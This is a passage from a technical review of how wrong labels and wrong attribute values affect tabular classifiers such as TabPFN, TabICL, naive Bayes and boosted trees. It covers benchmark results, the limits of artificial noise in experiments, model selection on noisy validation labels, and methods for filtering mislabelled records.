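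These tests make it likely that the pretrained networks tolerate symmetric noise well, probably better than boosted trees with default settings. The tests used versions 2 and 2.5 of TabPFN, whose developers have since released versions 3 and 3.5. None of the tests included naive Bayes, plain or regularised, so they don't show how TabPFN would compare with Khiops on a noisy table. Khiops averages over a much narrower family of models, which lowers its accuracy on clean data but also gives it fewer ways to fit errors.

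### Errors that depend on the class or the example

Bayesian averaging does not protect against one-sided noise. In the artificial tables used to train the network, the hidden labels it must predict come from the same source as the visible ones, so it learns to predict the recorded label, which may differ from the true one. A bank that records some defaults as repaid would therefore approve too many applicants at the usual cut-off, as it would with any other accurate classifier trained on those labels.

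A bank that knows its error rate can still correct the cut-off, but the correction needs reliable probabilities. In 22,820 evaluations on clean labels, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that TabPFN had the best average rank of the nine classifiers for both log loss and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies). None of these studies flipped labels at different rates in different classes, so they did not test TabPFN with a corrected cut-off.

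Only one study, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), has directly tested label errors concentrated on particular kinds of records. It first works out simple rules that reproduce the networks' predictions on 49 classification datasets. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the training rows, with weights taken from the attention in a late layer. TabICLv2 behaves like a classifier that averages the final internal representations of each class's training rows and picks the class with the nearest average.

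These rules suggest that the models react differently to wrong labels. A boundary halfway between two class averages stays in place under symmetric noise if the classes are equally common. That should help TabICLv2, although its internal representations also depend on the labels and could change with them. TabPFNv2 did well in the simulations even though its vote depends mostly on a handful of rows, which seems as fragile as a small nearest-neighbour vote. Its earlier layers, which already pass information between rows, may dampen isolated errors before the vote, or the vote may spread over more rows when the table is noisy.

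Biloš and colleagues then corrupted labels at chosen places in 24 datasets, with five repetitions each. They also tested Mitra, a third network of this kind. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from about 88% on the clean data.

| Where the wrong labels are | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the centres of the classes | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| near the class boundary | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
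| on the rows closest on average to all others | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |

The size of each drop depends on how many labels the attack changes, so the comparison with other classifiers is more informative. A small neural network trained afresh on the same corrupted tables lost at least as much as the pretrained ones when the errors lay at the centres or near the boundary. Boundary errors are the realistic case, because clerks misjudge borderline borrowers. When the errors fell on the most central rows of the whole table, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost substantially more than the small network. Clerks are unlikely to produce that pattern by accident, but a systematic mistake about the most typical kind of loan might.

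*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) provides a benchmark for example-dependent label errors in tables. The researchers damaged the attributes of the Adult income data by deleting values, adding random errors or multiplying numbers by up to 1,000. Five classifiers then labelled the damaged rows, and a randomly chosen one supplied each noisy label. Between 14.7% and 26.3% of the labels were wrong. The errors tended to favour one class, often the more common one when values were deleted, though rescaling numbers could push labels the other way. TabPFN is one of the five classifiers, which makes the benchmark an awkward test for it. A comparison that included TabPFN would reward it for reproducing its own mistakes, unless the testers first removed it from the group that supplies the labels.

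### Wrong attribute values

There is even less evidence on attribute noise. Hu and Ghelichi added up to 510 columns of random numbers to a table with two useful attributes, and TabPFN's AUC stayed high. This shows that the network ignores useless columns, as the selective naive Bayes classifier does, but not how well it tolerates errors in useful ones.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) corrupted attributes in ten datasets, but only to compare two variants of one pretrained network, a standard one and one whose layers share their weights. With noisy attributes, the standard variant was more accurate on nine datasets and tied on the other. With 20% label noise, it was more accurate on all ten. Its lead on an income dataset grew from 0.5 points with clean data to 3.0 with label noise, but its lead on a vehicle dataset shrank from 31 points to 19. These leads don't measure how much accuracy either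 variant lost to noise.

Biloš and colleagues also replaced each value with its rank in its column, which keeps the order of the values but discards the distances between them. TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points of accuracy and TabICLv2 lost 10.1, with wide margins of error (2 to 15 points for TabPFNv2), so the damage probably differed a lot between datasets. Mitra, which converts its inputs to quantiles anyway, lost only 0.4. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 evidently use the distances between values. An extra zero in a borrower's income also distorts those distances, but it hardly affects the rank-based intervals of Khiops.

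## How far do results with artificial noise carry over to real errors?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers flipped labels at random, and a classifier can average such errors away. *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) lists vague class definitions, labels that change their meaning and unsuitable annotators among the common causes of real errors. Causes like these repeat the same mistake on similar records, so the errors collect near class boundaries, in particular groups or in one class.

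*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of real and artificial errors. It contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. Users had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and experts supplied the right one. The researchers trained the same text classifier on the correct labels, on the users' labels and on four sets of artificially corrupted labels, each with 15% wrong, and always tested it on correct labels.

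| Training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| all correct | 74.9% |
| symmetric noise | 72.0% |
| each wrong label is the next category in the list | 71.9% |
| swaps between sibling categories, such as summer and winter tyres | 71.8% |
| swaps between categories that a classifier tends to confuse | 70.8% |
| real errors | 63.7% |

Real errors lowered performance by 11 points, and symmetric noise lowered it by 3. The classifier also learned the real errors as general patterns. On mislabelled products outside its training data, it predicted the wrong category that had been recorded up to 70% of the time when trained with real errors, and almost never when trained with symmetric noise.

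The real errors were concentrated in particular categories. For example, users often list safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots, which leaves few correct examples of safety shoes. In many categories more than half of the labels were wrong, so a majority vote fails there no matter how large the table is. Rączkowska and colleagues also tried nine training methods designed for noisy labels. The best gained 1.3 points under symmetric noise, but none gained more than 0.02 points on the real errors.

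The way the dataset was built may exaggerate the gap. The correctly labelled products are popular items, while the mislabelled ones came from customer complaints and staff clean-ups. With the real labels, the classifier therefore sees few unusual products in the right category, whereas random flipping leaves 85% of those products correctly labelled.

By contrast, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of mislabelling on the performance and interpretation*, found that random mislabelling exaggerates the damage done by real mislabelling. They studied 3,931 hand-checked software issue reports (the bug reports and requests that users file). The finding is plausible, because errors that favour the more likely class can do less harm than random ones. A test with symmetric noise therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from real errors.

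### An error that every resample shares

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan records, half labelled "repaid" and half "defaulted". Its 40 smallest loans all defaulted, but the bank wrote them off and recorded them as repaid, so 4% of the labels are wrong. If those errors were scattered among well-separated classes, classifying a loan by a vote among 15 similar records would almost never fail. But because every one of the smallest loans is mislabelled, the vote for a loan of that size would be unanimously wrong.

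Resampling doesn't help either. Bagged trees trained on small samples can outvote an isolated wrong label, but a sample a fifth the size of the table contains about eight of the 40 small loans, and only about one tree in 3,500 gets none. Nearly every tree therefore learns that very small loans are repaid, and averaging the trees doesn't remove the error.

Regularisation only sets how large a group of wrongly labelled records must be before a classifier learns the wrong label. Under the MODL formula that Khiops uses, the smallest loans get their own interval once 14 of them share a label, whether or not that label is true. A tree with at least 100 records per leaf would have to combine the 40 mislabelled loans with 60 larger ones, and would classify them correctly only if more than 50 of those 60 had defaulted. The bank can't detect the error from the table alone, so it needs outside knowledge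 to correct it.

### Wrong labels in the rarer class

Real errors can run mostly in one direction. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects and found that 33.8% of those labelled as bugs were about new features, documentation or refactoring. As a result, on average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

In 2009, Folleco and colleagues measured how much the direction of label errors matters. For example, a table of 1,000 software modules, 100 of them faulty, might have 60 wrong labels, an overall error rate of 6%. If all 60 are on faulty modules, 60% of the rarer class is mislabelled, and a majority vote among the faulty modules predicts "not faulty". If all 60 are on sound modules, under 7% of the common class is mislabelled, and a majority vote easily corrects the errors.

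The table gives the F-measure on clean test labels for six of the team's 11 learners, averaged over all datasets and noise levels. RIPPER is a program that learns if-then rules.

| Learner | No wrong labels hide the rarer class | Half do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 0.905 | 0.834 | 0.614 |
| C4.5 | 0.895 | 0.780 | 0.512 |
| Support vector machine | 0.888 | 0.588 | 0.423 |
| Logistic regression | 0.877 | 0.649 | 0.486 |
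| Five nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.732 | 0.494 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.822 | 0.713 | 0.669 |

Each of the 11 learners had its worst or nearly worst results when most of the mislabelled cases belonged to the rarer class. Naive Bayes ranked tenth in the first column and first in the last. The last column understates the damage because the team had to omit the highest noise level, which would have relabelled every rare case.

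Label noise can help when it moves examples into the rarer classes. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise* (2025) deliberately flips some labels this way to improve learning on imbalanced data. Zhu, Wu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Noise Impact on Cost-Sensitive Learning* that wrong labels become a more serious problem when some mistakes are extremely expensive, as a missed fraud can be.

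### When noisy labels can still rank models

Researchers usually choose a model's settings by its score on held-out records, whose labels tend to contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Whether the choice between two models is still valid depends only on the records where they disagree, and with two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of those records.

Let a be the share of these records on which model A is right. Let r_A be the flip rate on the records where A is right, and r_B the flip rate where B is right. Model A then agrees with the recorded labels on a share

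$$a(1-r_A) + (1-a)\,r_B$$

of the disputed records. If r_A and r_B are equal and below one half, the better model still wins on average. The label errors can vary across the table, as long as they don't depend on which model is right.

Even then, noise makes it less certain that the better model will be chosen. Suppose two models disagree on 100 validation records, and the better one, A, has a 60% chance of being right on each. With clean labels, A comes out ahead about 98% of the time. With 20% symmetric noise, A is expected to match only 56% of the labels on those records, and it comes out ahead about 89% of the time.

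If the flip rates differ, the ranking can reverse. With a = 0.6, r_A = 0.3 and r_B = 0.05, A agrees with only 44% of the recorded labels, so more validation data makes the wrong choice more likely.

In the small-loan example, suppose model A ignores loan size and has a true error rate of 5%. Model B is the same except that it has learned to predict that very small loans are repaid, which raises its true error rate to 8.8%. Measured against the bank's own labels, A's error rate is 8.6% and B's is 4.8%, so cross-validation on those labels chooses B, the less accurate model.

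AUC tolerates a wider range of errors. If the flip rate depends only on the true class, the AUC measured on noisy test labels is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} - \tfrac12 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

where α is the share of records labelled positive that are really negative, and β the share labelled negative that are really positive. Suppose 20% of borrowers default and the bank records 30% of those defaults as repaid. Then α is 0 and β is 7%, and true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.78 and 0.73. The order stays the same as long as α and β add up to less than one. Balanced accuracy follows the same formula. Plain accuracy doesn't, and a cut-off tuned for accuracy on one-sided labels reproduces the shifted boundary.

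Errors in test labels have misled researchers about which model is better. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, corrected the labels of widely used benchmarks. With corrected labels for the image collection ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 outperforms the larger ResNet-50 if enough of the test examples were originally mislabelled. The larger network probably reproduces more of the systematic labelling errors, which raises its score on the original labels.

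Comparing two classifiers by relabelling records by hand takes little work, because only the records on which they disagree matter. If classifier A is right on 60% of those records, an expert who checks about 65 of them, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of picking the better classifier.

Early stopping also relies on validation labels, and the best time to stop depends on the kind of noise. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost on measurements of seven types of dry bean, with 10% of the labels wrong. At first, the model predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled records. With symmetric noise, it took about 95 rounds to predict the wrong label for these records as often as the true one. It took only about 60 when all the mislabelled records from a given class had the same wrong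 label.

### Datasets that were noisy to begin with

The "clean" dataset in a noise experiment usually contains errors already. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the experimenter flips a random 20% of all labels, 26% end up wrong. Retained performance is then calculated from a baseline that is too low. A classifier that would score 0.90 on correct labels, 0.85 on the original table and 0.75 after the added noise has lost 17% of its performance, but the measured loss is only 12%. This favours classifiers whose accuracy drops most with the first few errors.

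Some researchers clean the data before adding noise. Moura, Prudêncio and Cavalcanti (2021), in *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters*, first removed every record that all of their classifiers misclassified. As with the filtered NASA data, this cleaning can leave the classes unusually well separated, so that random label flips do little harm.

### Finding and removing bad labels

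An analyst can try to remove wrongly labelled records instead of choosing a classifier that tolerates them. An ensemble filter trains several classifiers and deletes the records they misclassify. Moura and colleagues describe the two usual rules: a majority vote, which may delete many correct records, and a consensus vote, which deletes few.

Confident learning uses probabilities instead of votes. It trains a model by cross-validation, so that each record's class probabilities come from a model that was not trained on that record, and uses them to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as another. The software package Cleanlab can then rank the records by margin, the probability of the recorded class minus that of the most likely other class. If loan D is labelled "defaulted" and the model gives it a 15% chance of default, its margin is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, and its label is highly suspect.

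But a suspicious label is often correct. In a group of borrowers with a true default risk of 10%, if 5% of labels are flipped at random, only 32% of the "defaulted" labels are wrong (0.045 false defaults out of 0.045 false and 0.095 real ones). At 20% noise, 69% are wrong. A filter that deletes every "defaulted" label in the group also removes the real defaults, so the model learns that these borrowers never default. On the benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues checked, human reviewers confirmed that 51% of the labels flagged by confident learning were errors.

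The best detector varies with the dataset. In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) therefore trained a small neural network to weight eight detectors, including confident learning, according to 19 properties of the table, such as its size and class balance. On eight test datasets, the weighted combination only matched confident learning on average. It was better on a set of genetic variants and worse on a chess dataset at every noise level. Two detectors that look for unusual attribute values were of little use, because a record with a wrong label can have ordinary attributes.

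Their method of adding noise may have distorted this comparison. To imitate errors near the class boundary, they flipped the records whose current label a logistic regression found least likely. With two classes, flipping a label that has a probability of 10% gives one with a probability of 90%, so the model rates the wrong label as more likely than the original. Classifiers misclassify about one in seven records in the Adult income data, so noise levels of 5% and 10% would flip almost only records that the model had misclassified before the flip. Detectors based on a model's confidence could hardly find these errors.

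Finding wrong labels does not necessarily improve the classifier. Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, filtered 54 datasets without adding noise. Their ensemble filter removed the records that most of nine algorithms misclassified, with the threshold for removal chosen separately for each dataset.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, filtered records |
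|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Neural network | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| C4.5 | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Vote among all nine algorithms | 84.4% | 83.6% |

Filtering helped every individual classifier, though it helped the random forest least, and it made the voting ensemble less accurate. Without filtering, the ensemble beat every individual classifier trained on filtered data. Smith and Martinez reported the filtering threshold that scored best on each dataset, which favours filtering and makes the ensemble's lead more convincing. On the nine datasets where they suspected that more than 10% of labels were wrong, filtering and voting did about equally well.

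Eisenbürger and colleagues tested eight filtering methods on top of XGBoost with early stopping. Each method used one of four detectors and either removed or relabelled the examples it flagged. In the training data, 30% of the labels were wrong, and the errors depended on the class.

| Dataset | No filtering | Best of the eight methods | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 85.9% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
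| Covertype (forest types) | 76.9% | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| Breast cancer | 90.4% | 93.0% | 90.4% |

Every method reduced accuracy on Covertype, the most imbalanced dataset, where about 40% of the flagged labels were correct. Losses were largest in the rarer classes, and average recall, the share of each class that the model finds, fell from 62% to between 52% and 59%. The gain on the breast cancer data comes from a single run on a 569-row dataset, so it may amount to only a few patients.

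On Adult, the detectors reportedly identified wrong labels with more than 98% accuracy, yet filtering changed almost nothing. The detection figure is hard to believe because Adult has only two classes, so knowing whether a label is wrong reveals the true class. No classifier in this test got more than 86.1% of new cases right.

Filtering therefore adds little to a classifier that already averages over many records. It works best on isolated errors among well-separated classes, but a forest with large leaves or a heavily regularised model averages out those errors without it. Filtering helps more when the classifier copies individual labels or when the table has too few records to average over. In such a small table, it is safer to remove fewer records than the estimated number of errors, as Eisenbürger and colleagues recommend. A person who checks and corrects the flagged labels adds information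 that an automatic filter cannot.

A filter trained on the same table cannot detect the wrong labels on the bank's 40 small loans, because those labels all agree with one another. If a clerk correctly recorded one small loan as a default, the filter would flag that label as an error.
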